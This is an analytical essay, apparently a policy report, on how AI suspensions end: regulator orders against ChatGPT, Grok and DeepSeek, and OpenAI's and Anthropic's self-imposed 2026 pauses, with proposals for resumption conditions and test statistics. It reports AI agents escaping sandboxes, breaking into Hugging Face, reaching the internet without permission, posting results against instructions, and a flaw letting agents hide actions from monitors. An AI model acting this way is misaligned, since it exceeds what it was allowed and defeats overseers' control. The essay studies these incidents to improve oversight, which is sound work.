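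This suggests that narrow orders have an advantage. In 2021 Turkey's competition authority suspended a change to WhatsApp's terms that would have required users to share data with other Facebook companies, but it let WhatsApp keep operating. An order like this costs the company less each day (a lower m in the model), but users lose nothing, so the authority can keep it in place for much longer (a higher T). The Garante's order against ChatGPT did a lot of harm each day, to users as well as the company, and was harder to sustain.

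Competition authorities can also punish a company for breaching the temporary order itself. France's authority fined Google for breaching an interim order to negotiate with news publishers in good faith, and Britain's authority fined Facebook twice for breaching an order during its purchase of Giphy, a library of animated images. The Garante's penalty for the missing campaign was similar. It was overturned on jurisdictional grounds, so the outcome doesn't show that this kind of penalty is ineffective.

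The OECD warns that interim measures can create an incentive to slow down the main case because the temporary order removes the urgency. The long wait for the Garante's decision on OpenAI is consistent with this, but the simpler explanation, that the case was new and difficult, also fits.

### Rival explanations

**Market size.** A company should comply sooner where it has more to lose, which probably helps to explain why Anthropic negotiated so intensively after the US order led it to switch off its best models worldwide. But market size predicts the length of the other suspensions poorly. Indonesia has by far the largest population of the three countries that blocked Grok, and its block lasted longest. Meta's pause lasted nearly a year in the EU, against 59 days in Brazil. Each company faced similar complaints across these markets, and the authority's willingness to wait seems to have mattered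 more than the number of customers.

DeepSeek's behaviour doesn't follow population either, since Italy has more people than South Korea, but population is only a rough measure of V.

The link between lists of remedies and real change may exist only because companies make easy changes when asked. This is the most serious challenge to the idea that good design produces change. The companies that returned quickly mostly added notices, forms, filters or a classifier, and no company had to retrain a model before returning. Lists also tend to contain easy remedies, because an authority can describe a notice precisely but would struggle to describe lawful training in one line.

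Comparing remedies within a single case keeps the company, country and authority the same. South Korea fits the explanation that companies complete the easier remedies, since DeepSeek added an opt-out before it returned, but the harder task of deleting users' prompts remained unverified. Italy fits less well. After ChatGPT was back, OpenAI met a deadline for introducing age verification, which was harder than putting up a notice, but did not deliver the campaign, which needed no new technology. Ease explains much of what companies do before they return, but specific deadlines seem to have had some effect of their own.

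The Grok cases are the most vulnerable to the objection that the changes were coming anyway. X announced its main restrictions on 14 January 2026, two days before the Philippine block began, so that block can't have caused them. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, but Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, attributed the restrictions to a global backlash. Britain was also investigating Grok and considering a ban, according to the Lowy Institute. The Southeast Asian blocks may have added to the pressure, but the timing doesn't distinguish their effect from that of pressure elsewhere.

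Anthropic also had its own reasons to improve Fable 5's safeguards. It said after the suspension that it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. Without the suspension, it would very likely still have patched a jailbreak that Amazon reported, although perhaps not within 18 days, and not with the same promises to the government.

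In 2020 Japan's competition authority asked a court to stop the online retailer Rakuten from imposing a new delivery-fee policy on all its merchants. Rakuten then let merchants choose whether to take part, and the authority withdrew its request. The authority seems to have had leverage even without a court order, but Rakuten gave the pandemic as its reason for the change, so outsiders can't tell how much the threat of an order contributed.

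In the ChatGPT case, the objection tool for people who had never used the service is much better evidence of regulators' leverage than OpenAI's European office. The tool brought OpenAI no obvious commercial benefit and appeared only after the Garante stepped in. The office also gave OpenAI a single lead regulator and, eventually, the grounds for overturning its fine. The Cross-Border Data Forum goes further than the evidence allows when it argues that regulators' pressure helped lead OpenAI to set up the office, appoint a data protection officer and publish a European privacy policy, and that OpenAI would have done none of this voluntarily.

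## How developers ended their own pauses in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training their most capable models, set the conditions for resuming, and judged for themselves whether they had met them. Amazon had the same sole control over when to end its moratorium on police use of Rekognition, but it was only withholding a product from some of its customers.

In the bargaining model, a suspended company has to guess how long the authority will hold out, but a developer that pauses itself sets T. It still loses m every day, which gives it a reason to judge its own remedy good enough. It has to weigh that incentive against the danger it sees in restarting and how governments, customers and its own staff would react if something went wrong again.

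Self-imposed pauses also have advantages, because a developer knows its systems better than any regulator and can stop the riskiest work within hours while leaving the rest running.

### Two restarts before August

In the first half of 2026 OpenAI gave some staff access to an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes got around the limits on what it could reach, and once posted results on a public website although its user had told it to post them only on Slack. OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that follows a whole task rather than single actions. It described the pause on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

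OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI restored limited access. This is a better test than most regulators ran before lifting a suspension, because it started from known failures. But OpenAI also graded the test and classed everything the monitor missed as low-severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but did no damage because it timed out.

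On 5 July OpenAI's security team opened an incident after AI agents in its research systems overloaded an internal software service. The team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents were again exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

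Another team at OpenAI had seen signs of both behaviours in late May, but the people in charge of the July response did not know how far the behaviours went, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In effect, OpenAI restarted once the service worked again, without finding out why the agents had overloaded it. A developer's better knowledge of its own systems helps only if the people who approve the restart have that knowledge. OpenAI later promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

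### OpenAI's restarts in August

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. It immediately paused *inference*, or running trained models, in its research clusters wherever a model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided separately whether each workload, such as a training run or an evaluation, could resume.

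Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards, stopped for longer. The August measures overlapped:

- For two weeks, OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for release.
- From 7 August, it paused internal work with Astra, its next major model, wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls. It had just concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its own risk rules, as it announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
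- Until 28 August, it held back its largest planned RL run, which was for future versions of Astra.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the pause, but according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Fortune's headline, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), therefore makes the pause sound broader and shorter than it was, though the article specified that OpenAI had paused only some aspects of training.

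It is unclear how disruptive the hold on the largest run was, because OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" the run. Postponing a run that has not begun is probably less disruptive than interrupting one.

The two-week pause also only loosely matched the cause of the incident, because it covered models intended for release, while the attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI dealt with that model separately by quarantining its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were part of a wider tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the attack.

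### What OpenAI required of itself

OpenAI published its requirements on 18 August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, while the largest run was still on hold.

| Area | Requirement | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Stronger isolation for workloads that run code written by a model; no single break-in should be enough to reach the internet; continuous simulated attacks | None, though Astra and all cybersecurity work face the strictest rules |
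| Monitoring | Automated checks on all RL training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; for Astra, on all use with tools | An alert within 30 minutes as a goal; for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm |
| Alignment | Stronger evidence, throughout training, that the model behaves as intended; more training against cheating, deception and unauthorised access | None |

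The monitoring rules are the most specific. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored inference uses, and a company is unlikely to accept that much extra computing just for appearances.

The alignment requirement is the vaguest, although it mattered most for the largest run. OpenAI had kept that run on hold partly to collect more evidence of alignment. When it announced the restart, it said the new safety and security requirements were in place but did not specify what alignment evidence it had required or what result would have prolonged the hold.

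OpenAI did publish evidence about Astra itself. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and added *honeypots*, tempting targets that the model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses for customers, tried to get into them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The test is relevant, but it covered the version of Astra that OpenAI was about to release, and the restarted run would train its successors.

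OpenAI also calculated that its new monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had used hindsight during the investigation to improve the monitor's recognition of the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident. A new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

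### The September pause

On 20 September a research model in a training run got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. A configuration error let it send questions to an outside chatbot. Nobody has reported damage comparable to the Hugging Face attack, but the incident came only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new rules.

News reports disagree about the date of the incident. A syndicated story on NDTV gave 2 September, but OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduced, gives 20 September. The Tribune quoted OpenAI's figure of 11 days between the start of the pause and the restart on 1 October, which fits only the later date. 2 September is probably a misprint.

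OpenAI's incident report, quoted at length in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), described failures in isolation and alert response, two of the safeguards that OpenAI had strengthened in August. A single gap in the isolation was enough for the agent to get out. The monitor raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, they took about five times as long as the August rule allowed.

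OpenAI first stopped the affected run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, so the wider pause may have been somewhat shorter than 11 days. This time it said publicly, near the start, that it would restart once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, meaning attacks on its own systems to find weaknesses.

The part about the gap is specific, and a test can show whether it has been met. The part about red-teaming only requires OpenAI to do it, whatever it finds. A stricter condition would have required a result, such as the red team failing to reach the internet within a set number of attempts.

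OpenAI had teams of agents, running on its models with the strongest hacking skills, try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from isolated machines, and ways to pass messages between agents that should have had no contact.

OpenAI said the exercise found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were difficult to use or that the monitors would have noticed, and the agents did find some. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few services OpenAI had kept connected for purposes such as logging and authentication. In response, OpenAI patched software and tightened network restrictions. The exercise was probably a serious one, given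 how much it found, but the findings also suggest that the restart in August had relied on weaker containment than OpenAI believed.

### The terms of the October restart

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During training, it continued to withhold live internet access, which had caused the problem, and the models instead practise in an "offline world" of saved web pages. Brazil's regulator similarly let training resume but continued to withhold teenagers' data.

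OpenAI will keep the internet restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but the company did not explain what those improvements would look like, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The restriction was still in place on 18 November, when OpenAI set out its procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

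OpenAI decided never to resume training the model involved in the September incident, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. This was stricter than its treatment of every other model, for which it accepted that better containment was enough. OpenAI probably gave up less by dropping this model than it would have by abandoning a nearly finished product.

OpenAI also now includes large-scale red-teaming in its *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The September incident had shown why these arguments need testing. The safety case for the affected run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the live internet, and detection alone did not stop the run promptly.

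Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, so the documents behind the October decision were probably less complete than the term "safety case" suggests.

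By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI wrote that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That wording lets OpenAI decide which cases the group sees. The board committee is more independent than the team that wants to run the experiment, but it still belongs to the same organisation.

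The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Until then, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have believed that its most advanced training was still on hold. OpenAI had announced the August restart after four days.

Part of the delay may have been justified. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the red-teaming had exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Publishing such a flaw before the tool's maintainers have released a fix helps attackers. But OpenAI could have announced on 1 October that training had resumed and published the technical details later. A regulator that lifts a suspension usually announces it the same day, if only because users notice that the service is back, but nobody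 outside a company can see a training run restart.

### What the outside reviewers checked

METR and Redwood Research, two American non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI, examined OpenAI's monitoring system in 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the review ran from 21 July to 11 August and assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July. The review ended 17 days before OpenAI restarted its largest run and seven weeks before the October restart, so it could not have tested the remedies behind either decision. The findings could easily be mistaken for a check on the October restart because they became public on 22 October, one day before OpenAI disclosed it.

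The review was still valuable. Each organisation sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's premises with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. External review was most needed for faults of this kind, because OpenAI was relying on those monitors for its restarts.

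OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The pauses concerned research systems rather than products, so the assurance may not cover everything relevant to them. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The reviewers could not disclose on their own what it removed, although they expect more openness in future reviews.

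METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their findings on 26 August, two days before the largest run restarted. The report covered the agents' behaviour, so it could inform OpenAI's remedies but was not an approval of them. OpenAI named no outside body that had approved either restart. For Fable 5, by contrast, a government centre had at least tested the safeguards before the model returned.

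An outside reviewer could have checked a sample of OpenAI's repairs, read the safety case and published a short opinion on whether the company had met its own condition. The strongest argument for leaving outsiders out of the decision is speed, because OpenAI found and repaired many weaknesses in 11 days, and two visiting researchers could not have matched its teams of agents. But the reviewer would not have had to repeat that search.

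### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's first halts of 2026 also followed incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. The company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. It described these steps on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

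Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay he announced on 30 November. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of safety than it could then meet, so it had postponed *pretraining* from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the two main goals were better protection of the model's weights against theft and better alignment.

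The delay is to last at least six weeks. Amodei promised to extend it if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). Pretraining should therefore not start automatically in January, as it would under a sunset date. But the condition for starting is Anthropic's own satisfaction, and the paragraph on the delay quoted from Amodei's essay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) names no test, score or outside reviewer for judging that progress.

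Some progress on weight security would be fairly easy to measure. Anthropic could hire a team to try to steal the weights, and begin training only if the team failed. Alignment is harder to measure because researchers don't agree on how to do it, but OpenAI's honeypot test shows that a developer can at least publish a result for one kind of misbehaviour. Without any such measure, outsiders couldn't tell whether a January announcement that training had begun meant that Anthropic had met its goals or lost patience.

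The pause is also narrow, covering only the pretraining of one model, so Anthropic can keep selling its existing models and training them further. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, which would make the pause part of its normal cycle. Another commenter replied that an insider would expose such a deception. A leak is possible, but it is a poor substitute for verification, and Anthropic could do much of its usual work while staying within its announcement.

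But RogerDearnaley, also commenting there, pointed out that according to the essay, Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety and alignment, which is harder to explain as part of the normal cycle. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, six weeks of lost work equals about twelve weeks at the old pace, if the delay stops the work rather than moving it to another stage.

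Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day. The rise gives no sign that a short, voluntary pause frightens shareholders, but one day's price can't show what they thought of the delay, since the essay ran to more than 4,000 words and shares move for many reasons.

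### Stops and promises that ended without a restart

In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back, and gave the decision as an example of what it does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

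"Shelved" sounds final, whereas "more time" suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra may still come out. OpenAI has given no release date or test that the model must pass, so the suspension remains unresolved. If OpenAI releases a different model instead, it will have withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra without having to announce that the model failed.

The reported reason raises doubts about the August evidence. On 1 September OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model so far, and had singled out how well it stayed within its authorised scope. Within a month, the next version reportedly failed on the same point. Good results for one version are therefore a weak reason to restart training on the next. The earlier tests may still have been right, since further training can change a model's behaviour. In OpenAI's favour, its internal tests found the problem, and it gave up a planned release because of it, though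 no authority had ordered it to.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February. No actual pause ended with this change. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

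The reasoning is that a developer that stops alone lets less careful rivals go ahead. Amodei argued similarly in November that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. RogerDearnaley illustrated the argument with invented numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when your company gets there first, but only 60% when a rival does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

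The arithmetic is right, but each company supplies its own estimates. A rival that thinks equally well of itself will reach the same conclusion, so neither will stop, even if both would prefer that both did. A promise that applies only to a developer with a clear lead also doesn't apply when the race is close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, and Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is.

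Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Read as a prediction, the headline was wrong, because both companies paused voluntarily within the year. Anthropic did so in November even while describing its rivals as close behind, but nothing obliged it to. In the same essay, Amodei called for the government to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. That is close to the promise Anthropic had dropped in February, but it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

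## Writing resumption conditions for a frontier pause

A resumption condition is whatever must be true before a developer restarts the training, testing or release of a frontier model. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model once it is satisfied with its own progress on safety, but a condition can be much more exact than this. It can be a date, a list of measures, a test result, an approved safety case or a judgement that enough people agree.

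### Five kinds of condition

The simplest condition for ending a pause is a date. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers and independent experts to write shared safety rules in that time, but did not make the end of the pause depend on those rules. Six months was a minimum, but the letter gave no way to decide whether it had been enough. No major developer paused. A date is easy to check and neither side can reinterpret it, but the pause ends even if nobody has used the time. Amazon's original one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition had the same weakness.

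With a list of measures, the developer knows what it must do, and outsiders can often check whether it has done it. But the danger may remain after the developer completes the list, because the people who write it can include only the problems they have thought of. OpenAI strengthened its isolation and monitoring before its August restart, and an agent still reached the internet in September.

A test measures how the model or its containment performs, which is closer to what people want to know, but it has to be able to measure what the condition requires. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's threshold for dangerous self-improvement as too permissive and impossible to measure. It proposes that developers halt when METR's "time horizon" passes two months, meaning that a model completes half of the tasks that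 take a skilled person that long. This threshold is more exact, but two months of full-time work is more than 300 hours, and METR had warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

An approved safety case can cover risks that no single test captures. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would make an early version of a safety case a condition for continuing frontier reinforcement learning (RL) runs. A full safety case might begin with the claim that agents in a run cannot damage outside systems. The developer would divide this into smaller claims (the isolation has no gaps, the monitor detects an escape, staff stop the run in time) and attach evidence to each, so that a reviewer can challenge the weakest one.

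The method fails if the reviewer accepts a false assumption, as OpenAI did before its September incident, or if the developer writes only what the reviewer wants to read. The blogger thezvi raises the second problem in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* when discussing risk reports, which are similar documents. He doubts a law could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

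The fifth kind depends on agreement. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Requiring public support gives a say to the people who would bear the risk, which the other four kinds do not. But the signatories did not name anyone to decide when scientists had reached consensus. A few dissenters could therefore keep the ban in place for decades, or a government could announce a consensus that most researchers deny. A more usable version would specify a survey of a published list of researchers, the share who must agree, and a vote in parliament.

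### The proposals of November 2026

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published three proposals within nine days in November 2026. None is a complete resumption condition, but each would make a developer wait for something.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines principles for a law on frontier developers. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models, but could use it for safety work immediately. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

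Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives human researchers time to examine the new model. But the wait would end after 90 days unless the agency intervened, so a developer could go ahead even if its researchers had learned nothing.

Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk or reaches a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. An agency such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would set the thresholds, and he proposed no values.

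Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days on its own models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. The 14-day waits would then total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months for the proposed legal waits. Even the longer waits would not stop development, because the developer could keep using older models to build new ones.

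OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a common limit on how capable models may become. He would base it partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct token probability *pᵢ* at each of *N* places in the text, then:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

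A lower score means better prediction. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main dataset and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. A later model at 0.76, or 47%, began to solve open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%.

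Under his proposal, developers would commit not to cross the limit until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that he gave no value for the first limit and no starting date.

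A perplexity limit is practical because developers can measure the score throughout pretraining and stop before a model crosses the limit. Its main weakness is that it misses progress made after pretraining. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later training and from reasoning. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this gap, which helps explain why he wants other measurements too.

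Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. An independent body could partly solve the problem by testing every model on secret text that the body chooses and scoring per character instead of per token.

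On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that the limit could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman said the criteria for the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

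| Proposal | What would end the wait | Who would decide | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: waiting period | 60 to 90 days pass | An agency could extend it | The wait ends |
| Amodei: power to block | Safety and security match the model's capability | A regulator | Training goes ahead unless a regulator has blocked it |
| Pachocki: perplexity limit | A concrete milestone in monitoring | Developers, by agreement | The limit stays |
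| Altman and Brockman: moving limit | Proof of sufficient safeguards | Developers, through shared standards, and ultimately "society" | The limit presumably stays |

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identifies the main difference as who decides, since OpenAI relies on an agreement between developers and Amodei on a law. It adds that OpenAI's leaders named nobody to verify compliance and no penalty for a breach. The last column of the table is just as important. Amodei's agency would have to act to keep a developer waiting, so if it were short of staff, the waiting period would end automatically on a set date. OpenAI's limits would hold until somebody, possibly a developer eager to continue, declared the milestone reached.

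### What a test can prove

Pachocki's milestone and Amodei's safety standards would both depend on tests. Although one failure can prove that a danger exists, passing every test can only show that failures are probably rare.

Suppose a model tries to break out of its test environment in a fraction *p* of trials. The chance of seeing no attempt in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

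(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. With 50 clean trials, the true rate could still be around 6%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in all to support the same claim. If the developer changes the model after that failure, the testers must start again, because the earlier trials were of a different model.

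Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because a training run in which agents carry out a million tasks could have 100 failures.

Computers can run 30,000 trials fairly quickly, but it's much harder to make the trials independent. Testers could reach 30,000 by writing 300 scenarios and running each one 100 times. But if the model nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, the evidence is closer to 300 trials, and the bound is 1%.

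The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 3,000 trials provide evidence, and the bound rises to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, even a million clean trials provide no evidence about its behaviour in use. Testers usually don't know what share of tests a model recognises, and that share will probably grow. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

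Tests can also miss real conditions. If 1% of the situations in a training run resemble nothing in the tests, the model could fail in all of them, so the overall failure rate could reach 1% no matter how many trials the testers ran. OpenAI's September incident began with a configuration error, the kind of condition testers easily leave out.

### When to resume

However good the tests are, the evidence will be incomplete when someone has to decide whether to resume. A simple rule is to resume when *p* × *H* is less than *W*, where *p* is now the probability that resuming causes serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm and *W* is the loss from waiting.

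Suppose a training run has a 2% chance of causing €5 billion of damage if it restarts today, an expected harm of €100 million. Waiting another month would cost €40 million, so the developer should wait. During that month, its engineers close several gaps, outside testers attack the repairs, and the estimate falls to 0.5%. This cuts the expected harm by €75 million to €25 million, which is less than the cost of another month, so the run can restart.

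If instead nobody repairs or tests anything during the month, the estimate is still 2% and under the rule the developer should still wait. After three such months the developer has spent €120 million only to postpone an expected harm of €100 million. The error in the simple rule is the assumption that waiting removes the danger. A better rule is to wait another month only if the expected reduction in *p*, multiplied by *H*, is greater than *W*. When waiting changes nothing, the choice is between restarting and cancelling the run.

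Evidence can be worth waiting for even if it doesn't make the model safer. The 2% might come from a one in ten chance that the model has a hidden tendency to break out, which, if present, would cause the damage in one run out of five. A month of testing that reliably revealed the tendency would let the developer cancel the run if the model had it, and otherwise restart with little risk.

The answer also depends on who decides. If the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its expected loss is €10 million, so it would restart at once to save the €40 million. That is a strong reason to give the decision to someone else.

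The rule is much less helpful for very large harms. If the damage could be €50 trillion, a probability of 1 in 10,000 still gives an expected harm of €5 billion, and 30,000 clean trials could not show that the probability was any lower. The decision would then rest on estimates that experts widely disagree on and no test can settle. The 2025 statement's demand for consensus and public support makes more sense for harms of this size than for an ordinary security incident.

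### A sample condition

The draft below combines a list, a test, a safety case and review dates. It is for an invented case similar to OpenAI's in September 2026, in which agents have reached the internet without permission. Unlike in OpenAI's case, a government agency has stopped the training, using a legal power like the one Amodei proposes.

- *Scope.* The pause covers all of the developer's RL training, and all internal use with tools, for models at least as capable as Model X. It applies on any computers and to research models as well as products. Tests that this condition requires may continue on isolated machines.
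- *Evidence.* The developer submits a safety case that lists its assumptions. The case includes 3,000 escape tests, each in a separately designed scenario, with no unauthorised connection. It also includes 30 unannounced drills in which staff stop a run within 30 minutes of an alert.
- *Verifier.* An outside laboratory chosen by the agency writes at least half of the scenarios, keeps them secret, inspects the repairs on site and publishes its findings.
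- *Decision-maker.* The head of the agency decides within 14 days of the laboratory's report and publishes the reasons.
- *Deadline for review.* Every 60 days the agency publishes which parts of the condition the developer has not met. It may add a requirement only for a risk that someone has discovered since the pause began.
- *Default.* If the agency misses a deadline, the pause continues, and the developer may ask a court to order a decision.
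- *Reimposition.* After training resumes, live internet access stays off until the agency approves it separately. If an agent makes an unauthorised connection, the developer stops that run immediately, and the agency decides within three days whether to stop the others.

The scope includes research models because OpenAI's two-week pause in August did not cover the kind of model behind the Hugging Face attack. The draft also names a developer instead of relying only on a technical threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers because thresholds such as the computing power used in training go out of date quickly. It adds that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model, so the agency would have to judge the model's capability with that software.

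The required evidence is numerical because a company's own assurance could satisfy a phrase like Malaysia's "effective safeguards". It also includes the number of trials needed, which Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 lacked. If 3,000 tests produce no escapes, the escape rate is bounded at 1 in 1,000. Thirty drills without a late response show only that staff are probably too slow less than one time in ten, but even this would be informative after OpenAI's slow response in September. For a pause in releasing a model, the evidence could instead be that no known jailbreak rates above a set level on Anthropic's draft severity scale.

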